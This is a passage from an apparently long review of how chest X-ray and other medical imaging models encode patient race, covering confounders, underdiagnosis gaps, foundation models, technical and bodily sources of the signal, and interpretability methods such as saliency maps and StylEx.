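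Black and Asian patients differed significantly on the first component, but Black and White patients did not. In the network trained on race labels, race appeared mainly in the third and fourth components and disease in the second. Principal components are always at right angles to one another, and Glocker and colleagues took the separation as a hint that race and disease are largely unrelated in the model's outputs.

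However, the prediction layer doesn't have to align with any single component, so the model's outputs are a more direct check. Effusion scores differed significantly between Black patients and both other groups, even in the balanced sample. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the models used race, directly or indirectly, but said their methods could have missed weak links.

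### How much of the gap comes from the choice of patients

Glocker and colleagues checked whether something in the test data, rather than the use of race, could explain why the models missed more disease in Black patients. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were two to five years younger on average than the other patients, and their X-rays more often had no finding (36% in the test set, compared with 29% for White patients).

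The team resampled the test set, drawing images repeatedly until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They did not change the model or its threshold. The results for MIMIC-CXR were:

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, resampled | White, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a finding that the model called clear | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
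| X-rays without a finding that the model called clear | 80% | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Effusions that the model missed | 21% | 16% | 20% | 15% |

The first row is the underdiagnosis rate. The original test set had 6,891 X-rays from Black patients that showed a finding, and the model labelled about 1,720 of them clear, roughly 410 more than it would have at the rate for White patients. Resampling reduced the gap between the two rates from six percentage points to one.

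The mix of patients affects the underdiagnosis rate, even though the rate leaves out everyone without a finding, because some findings are easier to detect than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients whom the models missed were less likely than other ill patients to have an effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, 38% of White patients' X-rays with a finding showed an effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients'.

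Suppose a model misses 5% of X-rays with an effusion and 28% of X-rays with only other findings, regardless of the patient's race. It would then miss 19% of White patients' X-rays with a finding and 22% of Black patients'. The 5% and 28% are made up, but the calculation uses the real share of effusions in each group. A model that used no race information could therefore produce about half of the observed gap.

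Glocker and colleagues also tested the model trained at Stanford on the patients from Boston. Among X-rays with a finding, it wrongly classed 25% of Black patients' and 19% of White patients' as clear, the same rates as the model trained in Boston. This suggests that the gap comes from the test patients and not from something peculiar to one hospital's training data. But both models could have learned a shortcut that associates Black patients with clear X-rays, because in both collections Black patients were more likely than White patients to have an X-ray without findings.

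Two published replies to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already raised the problem in general terms. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that differences in disease prevalence and label quality make the gaps hard to interpret. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, argued that researchers must allow for confounders before attributing a gap to race.

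These objections concern the cause of the gap, not its effect on patients. The balanced test set is artificial, and among the real patients in Boston the model still missed 25% of Black patients' X-rays that had a finding. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that a higher rate of missed disease disadvantages a group even if lower prevalence explains it. That seems right, but if the gap comes from the mix of patients, removing race information from the model will not close it.

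### The gap that remained, and errors in the labels

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites this work for the claim that racial disparities tend to disappear after controlling for confounders. That is true of "no finding" but not of effusion. The model's miss rate for effusion was five percentage points higher in Black patients than in White patients, both before and after resampling (last row of the table). On CheXpert, the model missed 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in White patients before resampling, and 28% and 22% after.

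This gap has different causes at the two hospitals. On the resampled MIMIC-CXR data, the AUC for effusion was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, so the model distinguished patients with an effusion from those without about equally well in both groups, and the gap came from where the threshold fell. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, so the model was also slightly worse at making this distinction for Black patients. Part of the disparity may come from how staff took the X-rays. Lotter later reduced an underdiagnosis gap by setting a separate threshold for each view, as the next section explains.

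Resampling can't correct errors in the labels, because it selects patients by those labels. Suppose 100 Black patients have an effusion, but their doctors recorded only 80 of the effusions. A model that copies the doctors exactly would find all 80, so its measured miss rate would be zero, although it missed 20% of the effusions. A better model that found all 100 would seem to have raised 20 false alarms. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, a study that relies on their reports can therefore underestimate the harm to that group or rank the worse model first.

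The labels in these collections are another source of error, because software extracts them from the radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether this software works equally well for all groups of patients. Glocker and colleagues write that dealing with label errors would require careful re-annotation of the data. Until someone does that, it is uncertain whether the gap in "no finding", or its near-disappearance after resampling, reflects what happens to patients.

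### Foundation models

Since about 2022, developers have increasingly started from foundation models, networks trained on a very large collection of images for use in many tasks. A hospital or company can freeze such a network and train only a small prediction layer on top. If the foundation model encodes race strongly, every diagnostic model built on it gets the same features.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a foundation model by Sellergren and colleagues that was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. They tested whether its features differed between racial groups and between the sexes on the three components that mainly captured disease, and did the same for their earlier CheXpert disease model. They found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation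 model and 4 of 12 for the CheXpert model.

The diagnostic models they built on these features also had larger performance gaps. They measured performance as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For effusion in Black patients, performance was 10.7% to 11.6% below each model's average, even after resampling.

The backbone that encoded race more strongly also had larger fairness gaps, but the comparison covers only two backbones, which differ in other ways. The foundation model's owners let outsiders obtain its features but not change its weights, whereas the whole CheXpert network was trained on the task. The models built on the foundation model were also less accurate overall, so their larger gaps may come from features that suited the task poorly rather than from the race information in them. A later section discusses a 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and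 colleagues, which reported a link between race encoding and fairness gaps across many more models.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure use itself. They took the frozen features of six foundation models for 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and trained a simple prediction layer on them for each of ten findings. Then they calculated which part of the features a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, subtracted that part, and trained the prediction layer again. Their measure of dependence on race is

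dependence = AUC with the original features − AUC after removing race.

They did the same for 23 other characteristics, most of them diseases in the patient's record:

| Characteristic | How well a probe predicted it (AUC) | Loss of AUC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure reduced accuracy about twelve times as much as removing information about race. The models depended most on characteristics that were closely associated with the finding in the patients' records. The strength of this association explained about half of the variation in dependence, while the choice of foundation model explained almost none. Glocker's argument that encoding a characteristic does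 not imply using it therefore holds for these models.

Overall AUC hardly responds to the kind of change that would harm Black patients, so the small loss for race does not show that race has little effect on them. In a hypothetical example, 20% of patients are Black, and disease is equally common in Black and White patients. In each group the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves whose averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.856. At the chosen threshold, the model misses 20% of ill patients.

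Now suppose the model uses race to lower every Black patient's score by a quarter of a standard deviation. It then misses 28% of ill Black patients. The order of patients within each group does not change, so the only comparisons affected are those between a Black patient and a White patient. These make up 32% of all pairs, and the gains and losses among them nearly cancel, so the overall AUC falls only from 0.856 to 0.854. Removing race from this model would prevent missed diagnoses in 8 of every 100 ill Black patients but change the overall AUC by only about 0.001.

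Kim and colleagues also report that a model's AUC was on average 0.069 higher for the racial group on which it worked best than for the one on which it worked worst. In the six models they tested, removing race information barely changed this gap, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. They took this as a sign that the gap has other causes.

But their method could hardly have given a different result. Linearly removing a category such as race subtracts nearly the same amount from the features of everyone in a group, so their scores shift together and stay in the same order. Only retraining the prediction layer could change the AUC within a group. Measuring missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold would have been more informative.

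The paper reports other limits to the removal. A more flexible classifier could still predict race from the features afterwards, with an AUC of 0.91. A linear prediction layer can't use the remaining race information, but the fine-tuned models that hospitals commonly use might.

### Equal ranking with unequal error rates

Part of the gap of 0.069 may be chance. Each group's AUC is estimated from a limited number of patients, so there is always some difference between the best and worst of four groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimated how large such gaps would be if the models performed equally well for every group. They tested 117 models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine public networks, including foundation models.

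In MIMIC-CXR the typical gap in AUC between racial groups was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced 0.046. The gap was not statistically significant for any of the 117 models in either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. When the team pooled patients from all hospitals, it became significant for 40 models, so some racial gaps in pooled data are really differences between hospitals. In MIMIC-CXR, a gap typically had to exceed 0.08 to count as significant, so the tests could have missed smaller real differences in ranking.

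The error rates, however, differed between racial groups. The team set one threshold per model for all patients and counted false positives, meaning X-rays that the model wrongly labelled as having a certain finding. (In the studies of "no finding", a false positive means nearly the opposite, a missed disease.) In MIMIC-CXR, the racial groups with the most and the fewest false positives typically differed by 12 per 100 X-rays, and the difference was significant for 107 of the 117 models. In CheXpert, the difference was typically 6 per 100 and was significant for 54 models.

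Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical model detected 50 of 100 findings in Hispanic patients, with 13 false alarms per 100, and 70 of 100 in White patients, with 28 false alarms per 100. In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest detection rate in 69 of the 117 models. The differences in detection rates were not significant for any single model within either hospital, because there were fewer X-rays with a finding to test.

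We would expect this if some groups' scores were shifted relative to the threshold, which could also explain the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. Such a shift could have at least two causes. The patients in one group may have milder or different disease, or the model may lower their scores because of race. Differences in age and X-ray view don't fully explain the shift, since the gap in false alarms remained significant for 88 models when the team compared only patients of similar age with the same view at the same hospital. However, the team had no measure of the severity of each patient's disease.

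They also repeated the analysis with a backbone of random weights, and the typical gap in false alarms was 9.3 per 100, compared with 9.2 for the public networks. Balancing the racial groups in the backbone's training data did not reduce the gap (9.6). So the gap does not depend on the backbone having learned about race. The prediction layer could still be responsible, because the team trained it on disease labels and Glocker's probes had shown that even random features contain some race information it could use.

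Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers look at the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had earlier listed objections to separate thresholds. A threshold is hard to set accurately for a small group, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when race is combined with sex and age. The boundaries between racial categories are also unclear, and the hospital has to know which category each patient belongs to.

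### What would count as proof

The difficulty can be stated in terms of the prediction layer. Before the final conversion to a probability, a patient's score is the weighted sum of the features. The average difference in score between Black and White patients who have the same disease is therefore

difference = w₁(B₁ − W₁) + w₂(B₂ − W₂) + … + w₁₀₂₄(B₁₀₂₄ − W₁₀₂₄),

where the w's are the weights of the prediction layer, and the B's and W's are the average features of the Black and White patients with the disease. Anyone with access to the model can calculate this. If the result is zero, race does not shift the scores on average. If it isn't, the cause could be a cue to race or a real difference in how advanced the disease is, and the features have no labels that would tell the two apart.

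Researchers could separate them by training two models on equally large sets of X-rays, one in which a disease is equally common in all racial groups and one in which it is rarer in Black patients, and then testing both models on the same new patients. If the second model missed more disease in Black patients, it must have learned to use race or something closely linked to it. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with sex and heart failure, described earlier, worked this way, but with a much stronger skew than real data have. Showing that existing models use race would require a skew that matches the one in real collections.

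Researchers could also remove the race information from an existing model and count how many diagnoses change in each group at the original threshold. Because any loss of information can cause errors, they would need to compare this with removing an equally large but random part of the features. They would also need labels that do not depend on the original radiologist's report, for example from a CT scan taken on the same day. Askari and Golnari (2026) measured missed diagnoses after such a removal in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, but the result for race, described in a later section, was inconclusive.

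Even a clear result from either experiment would not show what the model responds to in the image. Some differences between racial groups may be irrelevant to the disease, while others may help diagnose it.

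## What carries the signal, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, researchers had ruled out many explanations for how networks predict race. Later studies tested possible explanations in the overall brightness of an image, the technical settings that staff use, and differences between patients in age, illness, tissue and insurance. Several of these carry some information about race, but none alone comes close to the AUC of 0.98 that networks reach on whole chest X-rays.

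### Brightness without structure

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether grey values are enough to predict race when all shapes are gone. They used 298,827 chest X-rays from hospitals in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis and from MIMIC-CXR, and reduced each image to a list of numbers:

1. They divided the value of every pixel by that of the brightest pixel in the image and multiplied by 255, which gives grey levels from 0 to 255.
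2. They counted how many pixels had each level.
3. They dropped the count for level 0, because black areas often come from later processing, such as rotating the image.
4. They converted the counts to percentages, so that large and small images were comparable.

The team reduced each X-ray to 255 percentages. Randomly shuffling the pixels would turn the X-ray into noise without changing these percentages. The team then trained neural networks and decision trees to predict race from the percentages.

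The best neural network had an AUC of 0.69. The article's headline result is an AUC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from all others. It came from gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This figure is doubtful because the results table lists an accuracy of only 68.5% beside it. About three quarters of the images came from patients who were not Black, so a program that always answered "not Black" would have been right about 75% of the time. The other three results on the pooled data have accuracies of 75% to 77% and AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70. The two numbers may have been swapped by mistake, since an accuracy of 77% and an AUC of 0.685 would fit with these results. For telling Black patients from White ones, the boosted trees had an AUC of 0.70.

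Even 0.70 is partly a result of pooling the hospitals. Suppose that a share p of Black patients and a share q of White patients have some trait, and that a network detects the trait with an AUC of A but learns nothing else about race. Its AUC for race is then

AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p − q).

About 54% of the Black patients' images came from outside MIMIC-CXR, compared with 26% of the White patients'. A program that identified MIMIC-CXR images perfectly, and used no other information, would therefore predict race with an AUC of 0.64 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28).

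Results from single sources avoid this problem. The best AUCs for distinguishing Black from White patients were 0.62 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.67 in Indianapolis, 0.70 in Atlanta and 0.74 in Minneapolis. MIMIC-CXR had the lowest score despite having by far the most images, although Burns and colleagues thought more data might improve the predictions.

On average, Black patients' images had more pixels at the dark grey levels from 10 to 65, which mostly correspond to background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs. The images had fewer pixels at the levels from 170 to 190, which correspond to bone and some organs. But an X-ray flattens the whole chest into one layer, so no grey level belongs to a single tissue.

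The first step of the method can also create differences. A pixel with a raw value of 2,000 becomes level 170 if the brightest pixel in the image is 3,000, but level 128 if it is 4,000. A metal object could therefore darken the rest of the image.

The team also checked whether scanner settings explained the difference in brightness. A neural network given the grey percentages from 72,188 images, all made with one scanner model in Atlanta, distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.65. The AUC rose to 0.74 when the team kept only images taken at the same tube voltage, although this left fewer images to learn from. It was 0.69 in a much narrower sample of male inpatients aged 60 to 80 with the same voltage and similar exposure. Grouping patients by body-mass index made little difference, with the best AUCs in the four groups between 0.65 and 0.67.

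The groups' X-rays differ in brightness even when age, sex, scanner model and voltage are the same. Differences in the patients' bodies could still be the cause. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may contain information about body build, and the percentages almost certainly do, because the same kind of network predicted sex from them with an AUC of 0.75. Image processing could also differ between the groups, since the team did not control for it.

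Networks given the whole images from the same scanner predicted race with an AUC of 0.99, with or without the controls for voltage and exposure, so most of the information must lie in how the grey values are arranged. The team points out that these results do not show that the networks use overall brightness at all.

### How staff take the X-ray

A technical setting can help a network recognise race only if it changes the image in a way that affects the network's answer and staff use it more often for one group than for another. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found evidence of both in two widely used datasets. The settings for taking and processing the image influenced models trained to predict race, and this influence partly reflected differences already present in the hospitals' data.

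This contradicted the assumption of Gichoya and colleagues that staff at a hospital X-rayed all patients in the same way regardless of race.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites Lotter's work as showing that view position (back-to-front or front-to-back) is a major contributor to race prediction. Networks can tell the two views apart almost perfectly, so A in the formula above is close to 1. If 60% of Black patients and 40% of White patients had back-to-front images, view position alone would predict race with an AUC of 0.60. It would reach 0.98 only if staff took almost all Black patients' X-rays in one view and almost all White patients' in the other.

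View position could still be one of many technical cues that add up, but the Atlanta images limit this explanation too. They were taken with a Carestream DRX-Revolution, a mobile machine that staff wheel to the patient's bed, where they usually take the image front to back. So view position probably varied little in this sample, and the networks still had an AUC of 0.99. However, exposure varied by up to a factor of four, and the controls did not cover the field of view (how much of the body is in the picture) or the processing software.

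View position may matter more for missed diagnoses than for race prediction. Lotter used view position to reduce the underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found, with a calibration that does not require patients' race. Lotfinia and colleagues write that Lotter chose a separate decision threshold for each view.

An invented example shows how this can work. Patients who can stand are usually healthier, so a model may learn to score back-to-front images as more likely to be clear. Suppose that, with one threshold for everyone, it misses 30% of ill patients in back-to-front images and 10% in front-to-back images. If 60% of ill Black patients and 40% of ill White patients have back-to-front images, the model misses

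- 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% of ill Black patients, and
- 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% of ill White patients.

If the hospital now sets a separate threshold for each view so that the model misses 20% of ill patients in both, the model misses 20% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients, even though neither the model nor the hospital has data on patients' race.

The gap in this example closes completely because view position was its only cause. Lotfinia and colleagues found racial gaps in false alarms that mostly persisted among images with the same view, so the gaps in real data must have other causes too, and per-view thresholds can remove only part of the difference in error rates. If these thresholds reduce the gap, that also doesn't show that the original model used race, since the model in the example responded only to the view.

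### Age, sex and recorded illness

A network can also predict race by recognising something else about the patient that is more common in one group. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), using 433,469 ultrasound videos of the heart from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford.

Their networks were much worse at predicting race than those in the X-ray studies. A network trained at Stanford had AUCs for race of 0.71 to 0.74 on other Stanford patients and 0.63 to 0.71 on patients at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60. Sex was far easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford.

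The team then created artificial links between race and sex. In a dataset with a bias of 80%, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. A bias of 50% meant the sexes were balanced in both groups, while 100% meant every White patient was a man and every other patient a woman. The team did the same with age, splitting patients at age 65. The AUC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the bias. At the upper end, it was about the same as the AUC for predicting sex or age directly.

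A network that recognised only sex would behave in almost the same way. With an AUC of 0.85 for sex, the formula gives an AUC for race of 0.50 at a bias of 50%, 0.71 at 80% and 0.85 at 100%. This assumes that the test patients had the same bias as the training patients. On balanced test patients, recognising sex would not help to predict race. In the reverse experiment, the team linked race to sex in the training data for a network that predicts sex. Its AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83, presumably because sex was much easier to detect than race.

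The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high AUC for race, but its biases were far stronger than those in the hospital's real data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. By the formula, this difference would raise the AUC for race by only about 0.015. When the team balanced the sexes, the AUC for White versus other patients fell by a similar amount, from 0.59 to 0.57.

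Illness is a more likely source of the signal, because its rates differ more between the groups. At Cedars-Sinai, chronic kidney disease was recorded for 41% of Black patients' videos and 25% of White patients' videos, and high blood pressure for 71% and 60%. A simple formula that used only such recorded diagnoses distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the network that analysed the videos. Duffy and colleagues concluded that most of the network's success could come from confounders.

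The network in that comparison used only one view of the heart. Combining four views raised the AUC for distinguishing White patients from others to 0.71, so the videos held information that the list of diagnoses did not, perhaps the severity of the same illnesses.

Duffy and colleagues' conclusion does not carry over to chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race far less well than the images did. They say they cannot generalise their results to other kinds of images. A heart ultrasound also shows little of the ribs and chest wall, and Gichoya and colleagues had found more information about race outside the lungs than inside them.

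### Race in drawings of blood vessels

In some images, the physical source of the information about race is known. A colour photograph of the retina shows pigment, which is on average darker in Black patients. Developers of eye-disease software have tried to remove this information by having one program trace the blood vessels and giving a second program only the tracing. *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the tracing removes information about race.

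They used 4,095 photographs of 245 premature babies, 94 of them Black and 151 White, all with healthy blood vessels. The tracing program gave each pixel a value from 0 to 255 for how likely it was to belong to a main artery or vein. The team then removed more and more information from these vessel maps and trained a new network on each version:

| What the network received | AUC per baby |
|---|---|
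| Colour photograph | 1.00 |
| Grey vessel map | 0.995 |
| Map in pure black and white, without differences in brightness | 0.999 |
| Map with every vessel reduced to a line one pixel wide | 0.990 |
| Only the pixels that the program thought almost certainly not vessels | 0.965 |

The test group had only 70 babies, so the small differences in the table mean little. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the team kept only pixels with values of 10 or less, leaving an image that looks black to a person. When they turned all its non-zero pixels white, the AUC rose to 0.997. The network did no better than chance only when they removed nearly everything except the pixels most certain to be vessels.

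Coyner and colleagues suggest that Black and White babies' vessels may really differ. Some earlier studies had found wider vessels in Black adults, but width cannot be the whole explanation because the network still predicted race when every vessel was one pixel wide.

The team favours the other explanation, that the tracing program works differently on darker eyes. Its developers trained it on a set of images in which 93% of the babies were White. It marked more pixels as possible vessels in White babies' eyes, perhaps because vessels stand out more against a lighter background. The faint, uncertain pixels would then reflect the pigment that the tracing was supposed to remove. But the developers trained the program on grey images with adjusted contrast, so it never learned from colour, and the team could not fully explain the result.

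If the team is right, the signal comes from pigment in the eye and reaches the second network through the software's errors. Similarly, in an X-ray, a small difference between bodies could lead the contrast software to change the brightness of the whole image.

The study's subjects were newborns, so a lifetime of different work, smoking or medical care could not have left traces in their eyes. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* offers a way to measure the pigment itself from an image, which would let researchers compare Black and White patients whose retinas are equally dark.

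### Insurance

If a network can predict a patient's insurance from an X-ray, the image must contain information about something other than racial differences in the body. In 2020, Jabbour and colleagues predicted from chest X-rays whether a patient was on Medicaid, with an AUC of 0.70, and whether the patient was married, with an AUC of 0.65. They suspected that other attributes explained both results. Their network focused mostly on joints and bone edges, which suggested it was estimating age. A later team led by Jason Adleberg at Mount Sinai predicted insurance with an AUC of 0.709, according to AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye*.

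Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to distinguish patients with public insurance from those with private insurance. They used only patients under 65 to limit confounding by age, because nearly all Americans become eligible for public insurance at 65. They also excluded every X-ray with a labelled disease or a medical device. The networks still distinguished the two groups, with AUCs of about 0.70 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 in CheXpert.

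Race does not seem to explain why networks can predict insurance from the images. In the 2025 version of the study, age, race and sex together predicted insurance with an AUC of at most 0.59. The best network had an AUC of 0.67, whether Chen and colleagues trained it on everyone or used only White patients. As with race, the information was spread over the image. A network given only one of nine squares had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.65.

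Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks detect differences in equipment, clinical setting or how patients reach the scanner. This is plausible but untested, because the team did not compare patients X-rayed on the same machine. The publicly and privately insured patients probably also differ in health. Americans under 65 who have Medicare, which the team counted as public insurance, usually qualify because of a disability or kidney failure. A person with either can still have a chest X-ray with no labelled finding.

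Insurance type can explain only a little of the race signal. The AUC for predicting insurance type is 0.70, so a network that recognised race only through insurance type could reach an AUC of at most 0.70 for race, and only if every Black patient had one type of insurance and every White patient the other. If the share with public insurance differed by 40 percentage points between Black and White patients, the AUC for race would be 0.58.

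### Technical and bodily explanations

An AUC is a misleading measure of how much of the signal a variable accounts for. A better measure is the number of independent weak cues that would give the same AUC. In the earlier example, this was about 30 for an AUC of 0.65 and 840 for an AUC of 0.98. A variable with an AUC of 0.65 therefore carries about 4% of the information, even though its AUC is almost a third of the way from guessing (0.5) to 0.98.

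The next table applies this to the results of Gichoya and colleagues, Burns and colleagues and Duffy and colleagues:

| Candidate | Images | AUC from the candidate alone | AUC from the images | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.4% |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Chest X-rays, Emory | 0.65 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Grey percentages | Chest X-rays, one scanner model | 0.65 | 0.99 | 3% |
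| Grey percentages | The same, at one tube voltage | 0.74 | 0.99 | 7% |
| Breast density and age | Mammograms, Emory | 0.61 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Recorded illnesses | Heart ultrasound, four views | 0.62 | 0.71 | 30% |

These shares are rough. They assume bell-shaped scores, and they can't be added up because the candidates overlap. They also measure only how much each variable reveals as recorded, and the image may show more. Still, the table shows that the known candidates leave over 90% of the signal in chest X-rays unexplained, while they may explain a large part of the signal in heart ultrasound.

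The strongest evidence for a bodily source is that the X-ray networks work well in new hospitals. Networks trained in Boston predicted race almost as well at Stanford, and those trained at Stanford did almost as well in Boston. Scanners, software and habits differ between hospitals, but the bodily differences between racial groups are similar in both places. A purely technical explanation would require staff in several cities to image these groups differently, and in the same way in each city. That could happen with view position, since very ill patients can't stand for an X-ray at any hospital, but it is less plausible for contrast settings. The Atlanta result, an AUC of 0.99 on images from one model of scanner, also supports a bodily source.

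Lotter found that settings affect race prediction and differ between groups, which is evidence for technical sources. *RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders, on evidence discussed in the next section. Together, these results make it likely that technical differences contribute, but unlikely that they are the main source in chest X-rays.

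If the signal comes from the body, it could still have non-genetic causes. Bones, muscle and fat also depend on diet, illness, work and where a person grew up, all of which differ between racial groups in the United States.

The two kinds of source are hard to separate because one can cause the other. A broad chest absorbs more of the beam, so staff may increase the exposure, and the software then processes the image differently. Comparing only patients with the same exposure would remove some of the effect of the body along with the effect of the setting. None of these studies measured bone, muscle and fat separately and then compared patients who were alike in all three. Burns and colleagues suggest using CT scans for this, because software can outline each tissue in them.

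They also propose a study that plans its X-rays in advance and takes them all with one machine, the same configuration and a fixed protocol. Researchers could go further and choose the settings for each patient at random, within the safe range. The settings would then have no connection with race, so a network trained on these images could not use them to predict it. The drop in AUC, compared with a network trained on the same number of ordinary images, would show how much the settings had contributed.

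## Interpretability methods that try to show people the cue, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have to suspect a cue, such as brightness, scanner settings or insurance, before they can test it. With interpretability methods, they start from the trained network instead and try to find out what it responds to. If they found a cue that people can recognise, radiologists could learn to look for it. Since 2023, two teams have proposed specific cues for race in chest X-rays, but nobody seems to have shown that people can identify race after learning one.

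### Saliency maps

The saliency map is the most familiar of these methods. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the network's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter, colours that pixel accordingly, and repeats this for every pixel in the image.

A heatmap helps when the cue is in one place and people can recognise it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a pneumonia model that relied on markers that differed between hospitals. If the brightest spot on the heatmap is a metal letter in the corner of the X-ray, a viewer can tell that something is wrong.

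Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that a saliency map shows only where the important pixels are, not what matters about them, such as their texture, shape or size. If the map marks a collarbone, the network may be responding to the bone's brightness, thickness, height above the lungs or sharpness of edge, and the map could look the same in all four cases.

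Knowing where the signal is helps little when it covers the whole image. If 1,000 weak cues spread across the image affected the output equally, each would account for 0.1% of the map's colour, and the map would be almost uniform. Gichoya's team covered the regions that their maps marked and found that networks could still predict race. A map could also mislead. If a network used a difference in contrast settings, the map might outline the ribs and heart, because contrast has its most visible effect at edges, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the network was using anatomy.

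Some saliency maps may not reflect what the network learned at all. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025) cites earlier work in which certain saliency methods did little more than detect edges.

People usually inspect saliency maps one image at a time and assume they will recognise the cue. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tried to avoid this by comparing maps over a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, needs three models: the disease model under test, a disease model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the patient characteristic, such as sex. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by average saliency, and takes each region's median rank over all images. If the tested model's ranking resembles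 the sex model's more closely than the balanced model's ranking does, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut.

OSCAR distinguished local cues from diffuse ones in tests on sex in CheXpert and in brain scans, but the team did not test it on race in X-rays. It ranks regions, so a radiologist would still not know what to look for in them.

### A standard for explanations

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets three conditions for an explanation of a vision model. People must be able to understand it, a controlled experiment must be able to test it, and it must allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. For race prediction, this suggests a standard with two parts:

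1. Changing the proposed cue, and nothing else, shifts the network's prediction of race.
2. People who learn the cue can then identify race in new images better than they could before.

An explanation can pass one part and fail the other. If a network responds to a difference of one grey level, changing that level will shift the prediction, but people cannot be taught to see the difference. People could also learn to see a real difference between two groups of patients that the network ignores.

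The first part needs a control, because any unusual edit might change the network's prediction. The researcher should make an equally large change unrelated to the proposed cue and measure how far the prediction moves.

A cue can also pass the first part but account for little of the network's success. If the network can use hundreds of cues, exaggerating one may shift its answer, but removing that cue may hardly lower its AUC.

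### StylEx

StylEx, a method from Google, comes closest to meeting the first part. It produces counterfactual images, which are versions of an X-ray altered to change the network's answer. Lang and colleagues used it for eight prediction tasks with eye photographs and chest X-rays. One task was to distinguish Black patients from all others among 47,621 patients in the MIMIC collection. They worked in four steps:

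1. They trained a classifier to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.96. The same network also predicted sex and whether the patient was over 60, so the team could check whether a cue for race was also a cue for these.
2. They trained an image generator, which turns an X-ray into a list of numbers and then rebuilds the X-ray from them.
3. Software changed these numbers one at a time and recorded which ones moved the race prediction.
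4. A panel of experts looked at what each of these numbers did to the image and discussed why it might be linked to race.

The second step differs from ordinary image generation because the classifier takes part in the training. The generator's weights change so as to reduce

loss = lack of realism + 0.1 × difference from the original X-ray + 0.1 × change in the classifier's answer.

Without the last term, the generator could drop a faint detail that matters to the classifier but makes little difference to the picture.

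The third step began with 5,952 candidate numbers. The team discarded the first 2,048 because changing them tended to produce coarse or unrealistic images. The software moved each remaining number up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 X-rays and counted how often the race prediction changed by more than 0.15. The team kept roughly ten numbers that changed the prediction often enough and in a consistent direction, and called them attributes.

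The panel watched animations in which one attribute changed at a time. A chest radiologist described each change. Social scientists and specialists in how people use technology then added their interpretations, and the whole panel, including machine-learning engineers, met to discuss them.

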